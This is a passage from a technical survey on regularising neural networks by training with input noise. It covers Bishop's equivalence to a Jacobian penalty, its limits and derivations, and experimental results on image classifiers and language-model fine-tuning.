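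Training with noise moves the best function slightly, to $\langle t \mid x \rangle$ plus a correction of order $\sigma^2$. The average prediction error for each input is then also of order $\sigma^2$. The curvature term multiplies that error by another $\sigma^2$, so its value is of order $\sigma^4$, and Bishop drops it. What remains is the clean error plus the Jacobian penalty, with the noise variance setting the penalty's strength:

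$$\tilde{E} = E + \frac{\sigma^2}{2n}\sum_{q=1}^{n}\sum_k\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial y_k(x_q)}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

This is the equivalence in Bishop's title. Tikhonov regularisers, named after the mathematician Andrey Tikhonov, penalise the squares of a function's derivatives. Bishop claims that the same function minimises the total loss in both cases, to order $\sigma^2$, not that the two penalties are equal for every network. The last step is the delicate one, because a term that is close to zero at a minimum can still move the minimum if its slope there is not zero.

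The argument needs three assumptions. First, the noise must be small enough for the Taylor expansion to hold. Second, the data set must be large, because Bishop replaces sums over examples with averages over the whole distribution. In a small data set, most inputs occur only once, so the "average target" for each is a single label, which may be wrong. Third, the network must be flexible enough to produce the average target everywhere. If it is too rigid, its errors stay positive in some regions and negative in others, and the curvature terms do not cancel there. Even when all three assumptions hold, the argument describes the end of training. Early in training, the average errors can still be large.

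Later papers drop the term for other reasons. Jacobsen and colleagues assume that the network's prediction errors on the training data are all close to zero. This is stricter than Bishop's condition, and it is hard to reconcile with the purpose of regularisation, since a network that reproduces every target also reproduces the mistaken ones. Ballyk, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech*, say that the term can be dropped if the network is nearly linear in the directions in which the noise moves the input, or if its predictions are nearly correct. They add that in the second case the approximation improves as training proceeds.

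Bishop's condition holds unusually neatly in *Conditioning noise is a free regularizer for LoRA fine-tuning* (2026), a study of a diffusion model, which generates images by learning to predict and remove noise. The researchers added noise to a separate input that guides the model. The target did not depend on that input, so the average prediction error is zero at the best solution. But the small-noise account did not fully explain the results, because the measured benefit stayed flat across an eightfold range of noise levels, while the theoretical penalty becomes 64 times as strong. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the stronger noise was outside the range of the approximation.

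### Earlier derivations

Bishop credits Andrew Webb with an earlier derivation of the two-term formula. In *Noise injection into inputs in back-propagation learning* (1992), Matsuoka had already tried to explain mathematically why noisy inputs improved generalisation, and concluded that the noise was equivalent to reducing the network's sensitivity to its inputs.

Matsuoka's conclusion resembles Bishop's, but the calculation behind it was faulty. In *A comment on noise injection into inputs in backpropagation* (Chandran and Matsuoka, 1994), Chandran objected to an assumption in the sensitivity formula, and Matsuoka accepted the correction. Grandvalet and Canu (1995), in *Comments on "Noise injection into inputs in back propagation learning"*, traced the conclusion itself to a calculation error. Bishop describes the problem as an inconsistent Taylor expansion that mishandled the second-order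 terms.

The curvature term is easy to miss. The main text of *Neural Smithing* (Reed and Marks, 1999) expands the network's output only as far as its slope, so squaring the error gives the Jacobian penalty alone. But in the full expansion, squaring the error also multiplies the omitted part of the output, $\tfrac{1}{2}\xi^2 y''$, by the prediction error, and the product is of the same order as $\xi^2 y'^2$. Stopping at the slope therefore gives Bishop's final formula without the argument that justifies leaving out the curvature term. An appendix gives the second-order version.

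If the equivalence holds, there are two ways to get the effect of noise without adding any. One is to put the Jacobian penalty into the loss and minimise the sum. The other, which Bishop takes from Webb, is to train on clean inputs until the loss reaches its minimum and then correct the weights once:

$$\Delta w = -\sigma^2 H_w^{-1}\,\nabla_w \Omega$$

Here $\Omega$ is the Jacobian penalty without its factor $\sigma^2$, $\nabla_w \Omega$ is its gradient, and $H_w$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the clean loss, both taken with respect to the weights. The correction is large in directions where the weights can change with little effect on the clean loss.

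Bishop preferred the explicit penalty to noise because training algorithms that process the whole data set at each step need many noisy copies of every example to average over the noise. His own comparison used ten. His argument is weaker for algorithms that update on a few examples at a time, because they can draw new noise at each step and average over it across many small steps. On the MNIST set of handwritten digits, Rifai and colleagues got nearly the same test error with noise (1.33%) as with the penalty (1.31%).

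### Where the penalty acts

The formula adds up slopes at the training inputs. Reed and Marks point out that classical regularisation is usually meant to make a function smooth everywhere, whereas training with noise reduces the slope only around the examples. The network's output can still change quickly between distant examples, and a classifier's output has to change somewhere.

A deliberately overtrained network with 671 weights and only 31 training points illustrates the effect. Trained on clean inputs, it separated the two classes with a very convoluted boundary. Trained from the same starting weights for as long, but with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1, it formed a much smoother one. The plotted boundaries show how noise changes the function when weights far outnumber training points, but they don't measure the error on new data.

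A penalty on the slope at exactly the training inputs can miss steep changes nearby. Rifai and colleagues describe an extreme case, a spike whose tip sits on a training point. The slope at the tip is zero, so the penalty is zero, even though the function changes enormously a short distance away. Adding noise to the inputs would penalise the spike, because the noisy inputs land on its sides. They propose evaluating the Jacobian penalty at noisy inputs, which also penalises the squared second derivatives.

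The kind of noise also determines which slopes count. If input $i$ gets uncorrelated noise with its own variance $\sigma_i^2$, the Jacobian penalty for one output becomes

$$\sum_i \sigma_i^2\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

An input without noise adds nothing to the penalty, so the network's output can change as steeply with it as the data require. Ballyk and colleagues derive the penalty for the general case, in which noise can be correlated between inputs. Their network identifies imagined digits from magnetic recordings of the brain, and their noise consists of real disturbances from eye movements and heartbeats. The resulting penalty is strongest in the directions in which those disturbances vary most.

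Jacobsen and colleagues apply the same principle to data that lie on a curved surface in a larger space, as weather stations lie on the surface of the Earth. In a space with many dimensions, ordinary Gaussian noise moves a point almost entirely off such a surface, where no real data occur. They instead project the noise onto the surface's tangent plane and show that the penalty then applies only to slopes along the surface.

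### The penalty for classifiers

Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss rather than squared error. For a yes-or-no question with target $t$ equal to 1 or 0 and predicted probability $y$, the loss is

$$-t\ln y - (1 - t)\ln(1 - y)$$

It is close to zero when the network gives a high probability to the right answer and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Bishop repeats the Taylor expansion for this loss, this time with the right weight on the curvature term. He then drops every term that contains the prediction error, which leaves

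$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{1}{y(1 - y)}\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

The factor $1/(y(1-y))$ penalises a given slope more when the network is nearly certain. It equals 4 at a probability of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99. This matches the loss, which is more sensitive to small changes in probability near 0 or 1. A drop from 0.99 to 0.98 doubles the predicted chance that the answer is no, while a drop from 0.50 to 0.49 barely changes it.

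The formula does not mean that confident predictions are heavily penalised overall, because the probability curve is usually very flat there. A typical classifier computes a score $a$, called the logit, and converts it to a probability by $y = 1/(1 + e^{-a})$. The slope of $y$ is then $y(1 - y)$ times the slope of $a$, and substituting this into the penalty gives

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,y(1 - y)\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

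The weight is now the other way up:

| Predicted probability | Weight on the squared slope of the probability | Weight on the squared slope of the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 11.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 101.0 | 0.0099 |

Both columns describe the same penalty. The penalty on a steep logit is largest where the network's prediction is least certain, because noise can most easily change the answer there.

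In logistic regression, the simplest classifier of this kind, the logit is a weighted sum of the features, so its slope with respect to each feature is that feature's weight. Wager and colleagues write the penalty over all the examples as $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2\sum_q p_q(1 - p_q)$, where $p_q$ is the predicted probability for example $q$. Ridge regression penalises only the size of the weights, whereas this penalty also shrinks as the predictions become more confident, so noise favours a model that can separate the classes clearly with small weights.

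Bishop's assumptions about data and flexibility are unnecessary in this case because the logit has no curvature and the two terms he drops cancel exactly, whatever the prediction errors are. Wager and colleagues show more generally that, at any noise level, the average rise in the loss does not depend on the targets and is never negative. Only the simple formula for this rise is approximate, and they found it generally very accurate when they compared it with the true rise for Gaussian noise, though somewhat too high for probabilities near 0.5 and too low for very confident predictions.

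### Noise in every layer

Training programs can also add noise to the values that one layer passes to the next. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extend the calculation to a network with Gaussian noise in every layer except the last. Noise from an early layer passes through all the later ones and mixes with theirs. After averaging over all of it, they separate out a main term:

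$$R = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=0}^{L-1}\sigma_k^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Tr}\left(J_k^\top H J_k\right)\right]$$

The network has $L$ layers, and $k = 0$ is the input. $J_k$ contains the derivatives of the final outputs with respect to the values in layer $k$, so it describes how far noise in that layer moves the outputs. $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, so it describes how sharply the loss curves as the outputs move. The trace, Tr, adds up the diagonal entries of the resulting matrix, one for each value that receives noise.

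For squared error with the factor ½, $H$ is the identity matrix and $R$ is a sum of Jacobian penalties, one per layer, the first of which is Bishop's. For cross-entropy with several classes, $H$ has $p_i(1 - p_i)$ on its diagonal and $-p_i p_j$ elsewhere, where the $p_i$ are the predicted probabilities. With two classes, this reduces to the weight $y(1 - y)$ on the squared slope of the logit. For both losses, $R$ cannot be negative, so it pushes training in a consistent direction.

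Camuto and colleagues put the curvature term into a remainder, together with higher-order terms and interactions between layers, rather than arguing that it cancels. They estimate the size of that remainder by averaging over 1,000 draws of noise. In untrained networks with six layers of 256 units, $R$ was larger than the remainder for every starting point and every noise variance they tried, from 0.1 to 4. It also stayed larger through the first 100 training steps. Bishop's cancellation cannot explain this, since an untrained network's predictions are poor. Their explanation is that wide networks behave almost linearly early in training. The test is fairly weak, though, because a remainder nearly as large as $R$ would still pass it.

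A more direct check was to train the same kind of network three ways: on clean inputs, with noise in its layers, and with no noise but with $R$ added to the loss. On SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, the test loss with $R$ stayed close to the test loss with noise throughout training, and both differed clearly from that of the clean-trained networks. This held for convolutional networks and for ordinary four-layer networks. The curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, a rough indicator of where training had taken the network, was also nearly the same with $R$ and with noise. The agreement was similar on other data sets, including one of house prices. Two networks can agree on these measures and still have different weights, but the results support $R$ as a description of most of what the noise did in these fairly small networks.

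Frequency gives another way to understand the penalty. A function of one input can be written as a sum of slow and rapid waves. The wave $A\sin(\omega x)$ has the derivative $A\omega\cos(\omega x)$, so its average squared slope is $A^2\omega^2/2$. Doubling the frequency therefore quadruples the penalty. A ripple with a tenth of the height and ten times the frequency has the same penalty as the original wave. Overfitting often takes the form of such small, rapid ripples.

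Camuto and colleagues showed this by training networks to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves. Networks trained with noise learned functions with weaker high frequencies than those trained without it. But the targets did contain high frequencies, so the smoothing that prevents overfitting can also remove real detail.

With noise in every layer, later steps through the network appear in more terms of the penalty $R$ than earlier ones. By the chain rule, the step from layer $k - 1$ to layer $k$ contributes to the slopes measured from every earlier layer, so it appears in $k$ terms. In the trained networks, later steps were smoother than earlier ones.

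A smaller Jacobian can also make a classifier more tolerant of noise. Camuto and colleagues use a result by Jakubovitz and Giryes for the distance from a correctly classified input to the nearest input with a different classification. If the score for the right class exceeds the next highest by $g$, that distance is, to a first approximation, at least

$$\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}\,\lVert J_0 \rVert}$$

where $\lVert J_0 \rVert$ is the square root of the summed squared slopes. Halving the slopes doubles this distance if the gap between the scores stays the same. If a network simply halves all its scores, the slopes and the gap shrink together and its tolerance does not change, even though its Jacobian is smaller.

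All these formulas average over the noise, but each training step uses only one draw. In the linear example, part of the change to the weight is proportional to $\xi^2$. With Gaussian noise, half of the draws give a value of $\xi^2$ below $0.46\sigma^2$, less than half the average, and occasional large draws raise the average to $\sigma^2$. Camuto, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric Heavy Tails and Implicit Bias in Gaussian Noise Injections*, find a similar skew in deep networks, where symmetric noise in the layers produces asymmetric changes to the weights, with rare but very large steps. Their analysis predicts that these steps pull training away from the minima of the loss. Consistent with this, networks trained with the noise in their experiments performed worse than networks trained on the averaged penalty alone.

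## Whether training with noise improves accuracy

The Jacobian penalty can improve accuracy on clean inputs only if the output of a network trained without noise changes too sharply with its input for the task. The mathematics does not show how often that happens, or whether noise works better than other kinds of regularisation. In experiments, training with noise has substantially reduced error on clean inputs in small networks with few training examples. In larger image networks, the accuracy gain on clean inputs has usually been small or absent, while the gain on corrupted inputs can be several times as large.

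### Early experiments with small networks

In *Navigating Noise*, Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues (2023) credit Sietsma and Dow (1991) with pioneering work showing that adding Gaussian noise to training inputs can improve generalisation. At about the same time, in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise*, Koistinen and Holmstrom measured the effect on two artificial problems. They generated the data themselves, so they knew the right answers and could calculate how far each network was from the best possible result.

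In the first problem, a network with 40 weights had to recover the curve $0.4 \sin x + 0.5$ from 40 or 80 points. The targets contained random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, which a network of that size could easily fit. In the second problem, a network with 44 weights had to separate two overlapping clouds of points in four dimensions. For noise training, Koistinen and Holmstrom replaced the original points with a fixed set of noisy points ten times as large, instead of drawing new noise each time they presented a point.

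| Problem and measure | Training points | Clean-trained | Noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve, mean squared error | 40 | 0.0218 | 0.0104 |
| Curve, mean squared error | 80 | 0.0076 | 0.0053 |
| Two classes, error rate | 44 | 28.1% | 18.9% |
| Two classes, error rate | 88 | 26.4% | 16.3% |
| Two classes, error rate | 176 | 21.0% | 14.5% |

These results are averages over 100 repetitions for the curve and 25 for the two classes. Because the classes overlap, the best possible classifier has an error of 11.6%. Training with noise removed more than half of the error above that minimum at every sample size.

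The conditions favoured noise, however. The networks had about as many weights as there were points in the smallest training sets, and Koistinen and Holmstrom acknowledge that their choice of sample size and target error partly explains the success on the curve-fitting task. They also tried kernel regression, which predicts a weighted average of nearby targets. This simple method beat the noise-trained network on the curve-fitting task and came close to it on the two-class task.

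*The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* (An, 1996) compared adding noise in several places, on one regression and one classification problem. Input noise improved generalisation in both. Noise on the weights helped only in classification, and noise on the outputs or weight changes had practically no effect.

A short calculation explains the result for output noise. If a random number $\zeta$ with mean zero and variance $s^2$ is added to the output, the average squared error becomes

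$$\mathbb{E}_\zeta\left[(y + \zeta - t)^2\right] = (y - t)^2 + s^2$$

The extra $s^2$ is the same for every choice of weights, so it does not push training towards a smoother function. Input noise, however, changes the output by an amount that depends on the function's slope.

### Gaussian noise compared with other regularisers

The early experiments mostly compared noise with no regularisation. Ferianc and colleagues compared it with training that already used a tuned penalty on the squared weights. They first trained without noise to tune this penalty and the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. They then kept these settings and ran 50 trials for each kind of noise to choose its strength and how often to apply it. They judged the trials on a held-out 10% of the training data and retrained the best version with three random seeds.

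The table gives some of their clean test errors on images. SVHN contains pictures of house numbers, CIFAR-10 has small pictures in ten categories, and TinyImageNet has shrunken ImageNet photographs in 200 categories. Dropout sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero during training, and AugMix trains on blends of several altered versions of each picture.

| Training | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
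|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 16.33% | 12.04% | 44.69% | 54.15% |
| Gaussian input noise | 16.45% | 12.02% | 44.34% | 53.28% |
| Dropout | 13.83% | 8.93% | 41.51% | 43.26% |
| AugMix | 12.28% | 7.48% | 30.09% | 42.49% |
| Random crops and flips | 14.67% | 5.39% | 26.51% | 39.73% |

Gaussian noise changed the error by less than one percentage point on every dataset, and the change exceeded the variation between seeds only on TinyImageNet. The networks had room to improve, since random crops and flips more than halved the error on CIFAR-10. Gaussian noise therefore does not necessarily improve accuracy on clean inputs, even when a network overfits.

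There are at least two possible reasons. The penalty on the weights may already have supplied most of the smoothing that noise would have added, or the networks may have needed a different kind of smoothing. A flipped photograph differs from the original in almost every pixel but is still a realistic picture of the same thing, so the network learns something from it that it cannot learn from small changes to separate pixels. Jacobsen and colleagues found support for the second explanation in experiments. When the data lay on highly curved surfaces, noise that followed the surface led to better generalisation than ordinary Gaussian noise, and the results depended less on the settings.

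Ferianc and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well the probabilities a network assigns to its answers match its accuracy. A well-calibrated network is right about 80% of the time when it assigns its answer a probability of 80%. They sorted the predictions into ten bands by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the gap was 4.0 percentage points without noise and 4.2 with Gaussian input noise, and the changes on the other image sets were also small.

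Accuracy can improve while calibration gets worse. Label smoothing, which slightly lowers the target for the correct class and raises the targets for the others, reduced clean error on CIFAR-100 from 44.7% to 42.5% but increased the calibration gap from 5.8 to 21.6 points.

The results for tables of numbers depended on the task. In classification, Gaussian input noise left the average error unchanged on three data sets and raised it by at most 0.2 points on the other two. In regression, Gaussian noise on the inputs, the weights or the values inside the network was among the most useful kinds that Ferianc and colleagues tried.

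Opperman, Bosman and Malan (2026), in *Regularisation in neural networks*, found that the effect of regularisation in general also depends on the data. They tested several techniques on ten numerical and image data sets, with two types of network. Adding a penalty term to the loss helped only on the numerical sets, while batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, helped only on the images. In many cases regularisation made the results worse, which undermines the assumption that a regulariser will normally help. Their benchmark includes dropout and noise on the weights but not input noise, so it is only indirect evidence on whether input noise improves accuracy on clean data.

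### Noise in some epochs only

Wiemann and colleagues report more consistent gains in accuracy on clean images from a different schedule. They trained on clean images for five epochs (passes through the training set), added noise to all the images for one epoch, and repeated the cycle, rather than adding noise in every epoch.

They also limited the size of the weight changes in noisy epochs. Each training step follows the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss changes fastest and how steep that change is. Late in training, the gradients on clean images are small, and a sudden switch to noisy images produces much larger ones that can undo earlier progress. Wiemann and colleagues therefore rescaled each noisy gradient:

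$$g_{\text{used}} = f\,\frac{\lVert g_{\text{clean}}\rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{noisy}}\rVert}\,g_{\text{noisy}}$$

Here $\lVert g_{\text{clean}}\rVert$ is the average length of the gradients in the last clean epoch. With $f$ set to 0.4, a noisy gradient kept its direction but was 40% as long as a typical clean one.

The table shows their main results with standard errors. The corruption errors are again plain averages.

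| Network and data | Noise in training | Clean error | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | None | 25.7% ± 0.3 | 52.6% ± 0.4 |
| | Gaussian | 24.9% ± 0.3 | 47.5% ± 0.4 |
| | Impulse | 24.8% ± 0.4 | 49.3% ± 0.3 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | None | 25.8% ± 0.1 | 89.1% ± 0.2 |
| | Gaussian | 25.5% ± 0.2 | 88.2% ± 0.2 |
| | Impulse | 25.1% ± 0.2 | 87.3% ± 0.1 |
| ViT, ImageNet | None | 20.1% ± 0.3 | 69.5% ± 0.4 |
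| | Gaussian | 19.5% ± 0.2 | 66.1% ± 0.1 |
| | Impulse | 20.0% ± 0.2 | 67.7% ± 0.3 |

The clean error fell in every row with noise, but several of the gains are small relative to their uncertainty. On CIFAR-100, Gaussian noise lowered the clean error by 0.8 points. If the two averages are independent, the standard error of their difference is about 0.4 points, so the gain is just under two standard errors. The corruption gain of 5.1 points is about nine standard errors. The clearest gain in clean error is 0.7 points, about three standard errors, for the ResNet50 with impulse noise.

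The choice of settings may also have slightly exaggerated the gains in accuracy on clean data. Wiemann and colleagues chose the number of clean epochs for its performance on clean data, and $f = 0.4$ was roughly the best value in each case. If they judged this on the test images, they selected and evaluated the method on the same data. The Gaussian result for CIFAR-100 is also inconsistent, because it matches their separate run with ten clean epochs per noisy one rather than the run with five. The run with five gave a clean error of 25.0% and a corruption error of 46.3%, so the conclusion would be much the same.

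Wiemann and colleagues repeated the comparison with noise added to four other training techniques, including AugMix. On CIFAR-100, adding noise never raised the average clean error. On ImageNet, it raised that error in 4 of the 20 comparisons, by 0.1 to 0.4 points. AugMix alone had a much larger effect on corrupted CIFAR-100 images than noise alone, cutting the error from 52.6% to 36.9%. Adding Gaussian noise to AugMix lowered it further, to 35.3%.

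With all five training methods, the ImageNet ResNet50 had a lower corruption error when trained with impulse noise than with Gaussian noise, while the ImageNet ViT did better with Gaussian noise. Wiemann and colleagues relate this to the weaknesses in the saliency maps. Impulse noise makes single pixels unreliable, which counters the tendency of convolutional networks to depend on a few of them, and Gaussian noise hides the faint patterns that can mislead a ViT. After noise training, the ResNet50's saliency maps covered more of the object, while the ViT's concentrated more closely on it.

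The WideResNet fits this explanation less well. It is also convolutional, but Gaussian noise gave it a lower corruption error than impulse noise did with all five training methods. On the 12 corruptions other than noise, neither kind of training noise was consistently better. The advantage of impulse noise for the ResNet50 may therefore depend on the data or the training procedure as well as the network's design.

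The clean gain depended heavily on rescaling the gradients. Without it, Gaussian noise raised the WideResNet's clean error to 27.6%, nearly two points above clean training, and impulse noise raised it to 26.0%. However, the corruption errors were lower than with rescaling, at 43.1% and 47.2%. Stronger noisy updates thus made the network better on corrupted images but worse on clean ones.

Wiemann and colleagues also compared schedules for adding impulse noise that replaced 65% of the pixel values. They tried noise throughout training, noise only early or only late, and noise that gradually decreased. A schedule of ten clean epochs followed by five noisy ones reached the highest final accuracy on both clean and noisy test images. It beat training only on noisy images, even when the test images were noisy.

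They suggest that the noisy epochs push the weights out of narrow minima of the loss, where a small change in the weights raises the loss sharply, and that the clean epochs stop the network from forgetting fine detail. The accuracy curves are consistent with this but do not prove it, since ordinary smoothing combined with regular training on clean images could produce similar curves. With two thirds of the pixels replaced, the noise is also far too strong for the small-noise formula to be reliable.

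### Noise in language models

A language model first converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. In *NEFTune*, Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023) added noise to these embeddings during instruction fine-tuning, the stage when a model learns from example requests and answers. For a text of $L$ tokens with $d$ numbers each, they drew $Ld$ random numbers between −1 and 1 and multiplied each by $\alpha/\sqrt{Ld}$. The overall size of the noise (its Euclidean norm) is then about $\alpha/\sqrt{3}$, however long the text is.

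The reported gains for language models were far larger than those for images. GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 805 requests with an older model's answers. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 picked the tested model's answer over the older model's. Adding noise during training on the Alpaca data set raised the win rate of a LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion weights from 29.8% to 64.7%. The average over four training sets rose from 57.7% to 72.8%.

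Some of the evidence suggests that noise acts as regularisation by reducing overfitting. The model trained with noise had a higher loss on the Alpaca training data than the model trained without it, but a slightly lower loss on a different set of instructions. Its answers to the training requests also repeated less of the reference answers' wording.

A win rate measures how often judges prefer a model's answers, not how often those answers are correct. The noise-trained models wrote longer answers, which both people and automatic judges tend to prefer, though Jain and colleagues argue that length alone cannot explain the improvement. Scores hardly changed on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, where answer length plays no role. The gains in win rate were also smaller with a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added weights. The method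 remains in use. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026), for example, uses it to train a model to find companies, dates and sums of money in financial text.

Adding noise inside the model has had smaller effects. *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the effect varied with the task and the model. In one of the better cases, noise in three layers raised Mistral-7B's score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 44.3 to 45.8. The study tried several combinations of layers and noise levels, so a gain this size in one of them could partly be luck.

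When pretraining a language model to predict the next token in ordinary text, researchers can replace some of the input tokens with random ones. The target is still the true next token, so only the input is noisy (*Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, 2026). This resembles impulse noise because nothing marks the replaced tokens. Masking instead replaces tokens with a special symbol, which resembles missing-feature data that comes with a mask showing which features are missing.

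*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares masking tokens with replacing them in models that see the same limited text many times and therefore tend to overfit. Both methods lowered the loss relative to training without noise. Replacing 15% of the tokens gave the lowest loss of any single method, 3.841, compared with 3.910 for masking 15% at the same point in training. The paper's explanation is that a model must use the context to work out that a replaced token is wrong, whereas a mask marks where the gap is. Noise clearly improved performance on clean text here, in a setting where overfitting was the main problem.

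*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) altered characters in some of the requests used for instruction tuning. Accuracy on misspelt requests improved, while accuracy on clean ones stayed within a point of the baseline.

### Choosing the noise level

Kernel regression helps to explain what too little or too much noise does. A noisy input at $x$ could have come from any of the training examples, but it more probably came from a nearby one. The best prediction is therefore an average of the targets, weighted by how likely each example is to be the source. For Gaussian noise, Koistinen and Holmstrom's formula becomes

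$$y_\sigma(x) = \frac{\sum_q t_q\, e^{-\lVert x - x_q\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_q e^{-\lVert x - x_q\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

A sufficiently flexible network trained with noise approaches this function, even when the noise is not small. Suppose there are two training examples, at $x = 0$ with target 0 and at $x = 1$ with target 1. At $x = 0.2$, the formula gives 0.001 for σ = 0.2, 0.23 for σ = 0.5 and 0.43 for σ = 1. With very little noise, the function nearly equals the target of the nearest example, even if that target is wrong. It is close to the average target, 0.5, almost everywhere when there is a lot of noise.

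Training usually needs less added noise when there is more data, because even a small neighbourhood then contains enough examples to average out their errors. In Koistinen and Holmstrom's curve problem, the average selected noise level fell from 0.149 with 40 points to 0.114 with 80. In their classification problem, they chose the level separately for each class, and the class with twice the spread received about twice as much noise.

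They chose these noise levels by cross-validation. For each candidate level, they left out one training point at a time, spread Gaussian noise around the others and calculated how probable this made the missing point. They then picked the level that made the left-out points most probable overall. If the points were not left out, the method would always select zero noise, which places all the probability exactly on the training points.

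The more direct method is to train a network at each of several noise levels and compare their errors on validation data. The test set should play no part in this choice. A level that works on one data set may not suit another. When Ferianc and colleagues applied the settings they had tuned on SVHN to CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise raised the clean error from 16.1% to 16.7%.

The validation data should also resemble the inputs the network will meet in use, because the best noise level for clean inputs is generally not the best for noisy ones. A linear model shows why. Suppose the right answer equals a single feature with mean 0 and variance 1, so the correct weight is 1, but errors in a small training set lead clean training to a weight of 1.1. By the ridge formula, training with noise shrinks the weight to $1.1/(1 + \sigma^2)$. If the test inputs contain noise with standard deviation 0.5, the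 expected squared error is

$$(w - 1)^2 + 0.25\,w^2$$

The first term is the error on clean inputs, and the second comes from test noise passing through the model.

| Training noise σ | Weight | Clean error | Error on noisy inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 0.010 | 0.313 |
| 0.32 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.200 |

A moderate amount of noise corrects the overfitted weight and lowers the error on both clean and noisy inputs. More noise than that makes the weight too small for clean inputs but still helps on noisy ones, because a smaller weight passes on less of the noise. If clean training had given a weight of 0.9, any training noise would have raised the error on clean inputs, while some would still have reduced the error on noisy inputs.

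Ferianc and colleagues found that Gaussian noise lowered the error on corrupted images by at most about half a point. The gain was small because they chose the noise level on clean validation data, which favours weak noise.

Wiemann and colleagues varied the amount of noise by changing how often they used it, and their results show the same conflict. The table gives their WideResNet's errors on CIFAR-100 for different numbers of clean epochs between noisy ones.

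| Clean epochs per noisy epoch | Clean error, Gaussian | Corruption error, Gaussian | Clean error, impulse | Corruption error, impulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always noisy) | 43.4% | 50.7% | 42.0% | 56.0% |
| 1 | 28.3% | 42.3% | 25.3% | 48.8% |
| 2 | 26.0% | 43.9% | 25.3% | 49.0% |
| 5 | 25.0% | 46.3% | 24.9% | 50.4% |
| 10 | 24.9% | 47.5% | 25.4% | 51.3% |
| 50 | 25.6% | 52.2% | 25.6% | 52.8% |
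| No noise | 25.7% | 52.6% | 25.7% | 52.6% |

Error on clean images was lowest with five or ten clean epochs per noisy epoch, while corruption error was lowest with one clean epoch per noisy epoch. Using noise in every epoch gave much higher error on clean images, and with impulse noise it also raised corruption error above that of training without noise.

The best ratio of clean to noisy epochs depends on the share $p$ of inputs that will be corrupted in use. If those inputs resemble the benchmark's corrupted images and the rest are clean, the overall error is $(1 - p)$ times the clean error plus $p$ times the corruption error. For Gaussian noise, training with five clean epochs per noisy epoch gives a lower overall error than training with two when $p$ is below about 29%. Alternating clean and noisy epochs is best only when $p$ is above about 59%.

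## Where the smoothness-penalty account fails mathematically

According to Bishop's equivalence, training with small input noise gives the same network as training on clean inputs with a Jacobian penalty. In some simple problems that can be solved exactly, the two results differ however small the noise is. The equivalence also assumes plenty of data, a smooth network and noise that averages to zero. It describes the average loss, whereas training takes random steps.

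### The curvature term and the position of the minimum

Bishop drops the curvature term because it is negligible at the function that minimises the loss, but the term can still have a nonzero slope there, which would shift the minimum.

Suppose that the inputs are spread evenly over a long range, the target is exactly $\sin(kx)$, and the network's output is $A\sin(kx)$. Clean training gives $A = 1$. Apart from a common factor of ½, the approximate loss under noise has three parts:

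| Part of the loss | Value | Slope at A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | $(A-1)^2$ | 0 |
| Jacobian penalty | $k^2\sigma^2A^2$ | $2k^2\sigma^2$ |
| Curvature term | $k^2\sigma^2A(1-A)$ | $-k^2\sigma^2$ |

The curvature term is zero at $A = 1$, but its slope there cancels half of the penalty's slope. Minimising the sum of all three parts gives $A = 1 - k^2\sigma^2/2$. Without the curvature term, the minimum is at $A = 1/(1 + k^2\sigma^2)$, which is about $1 - k^2\sigma^2$ for small noise, so the penalty alone shrinks the wave about twice as much as the noise does.

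The same example has an exact solution for noise of any size. A noisy input could have come from many clean inputs, and the best output is the average of their targets. *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input* (Reed, Marks and Oh, 1992) shows that if the training data cover the whole input space, this average is the target function blurred by the noise distribution. Gaussian blurring keeps the frequency of a sine wave and multiplies its amplitude by $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$.

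| kσ | Height after noise training | Height with the Jacobian penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| 0.5 | 0.882 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.100 |

Noise removes more of the wave than the penalty does when kσ is above about 1.6, and less when it is below. Both methods suppress high frequencies, but to very different degrees.

Halving the penalty would correct the small-noise result for this example but not in general. Let $m(x)$ be the average target at $x$ and $p(x)$ the density of the inputs. For a fully flexible network with one input, the best functions are, to order $\sigma^2$,

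$$y_{\text{noise}} = m + \sigma^2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}m'' + \frac{m'p'}{p}\right), \qquad y_{\text{penalty}} = m + \sigma^2\left(m'' + \frac{m'p'}{p}\right)$$

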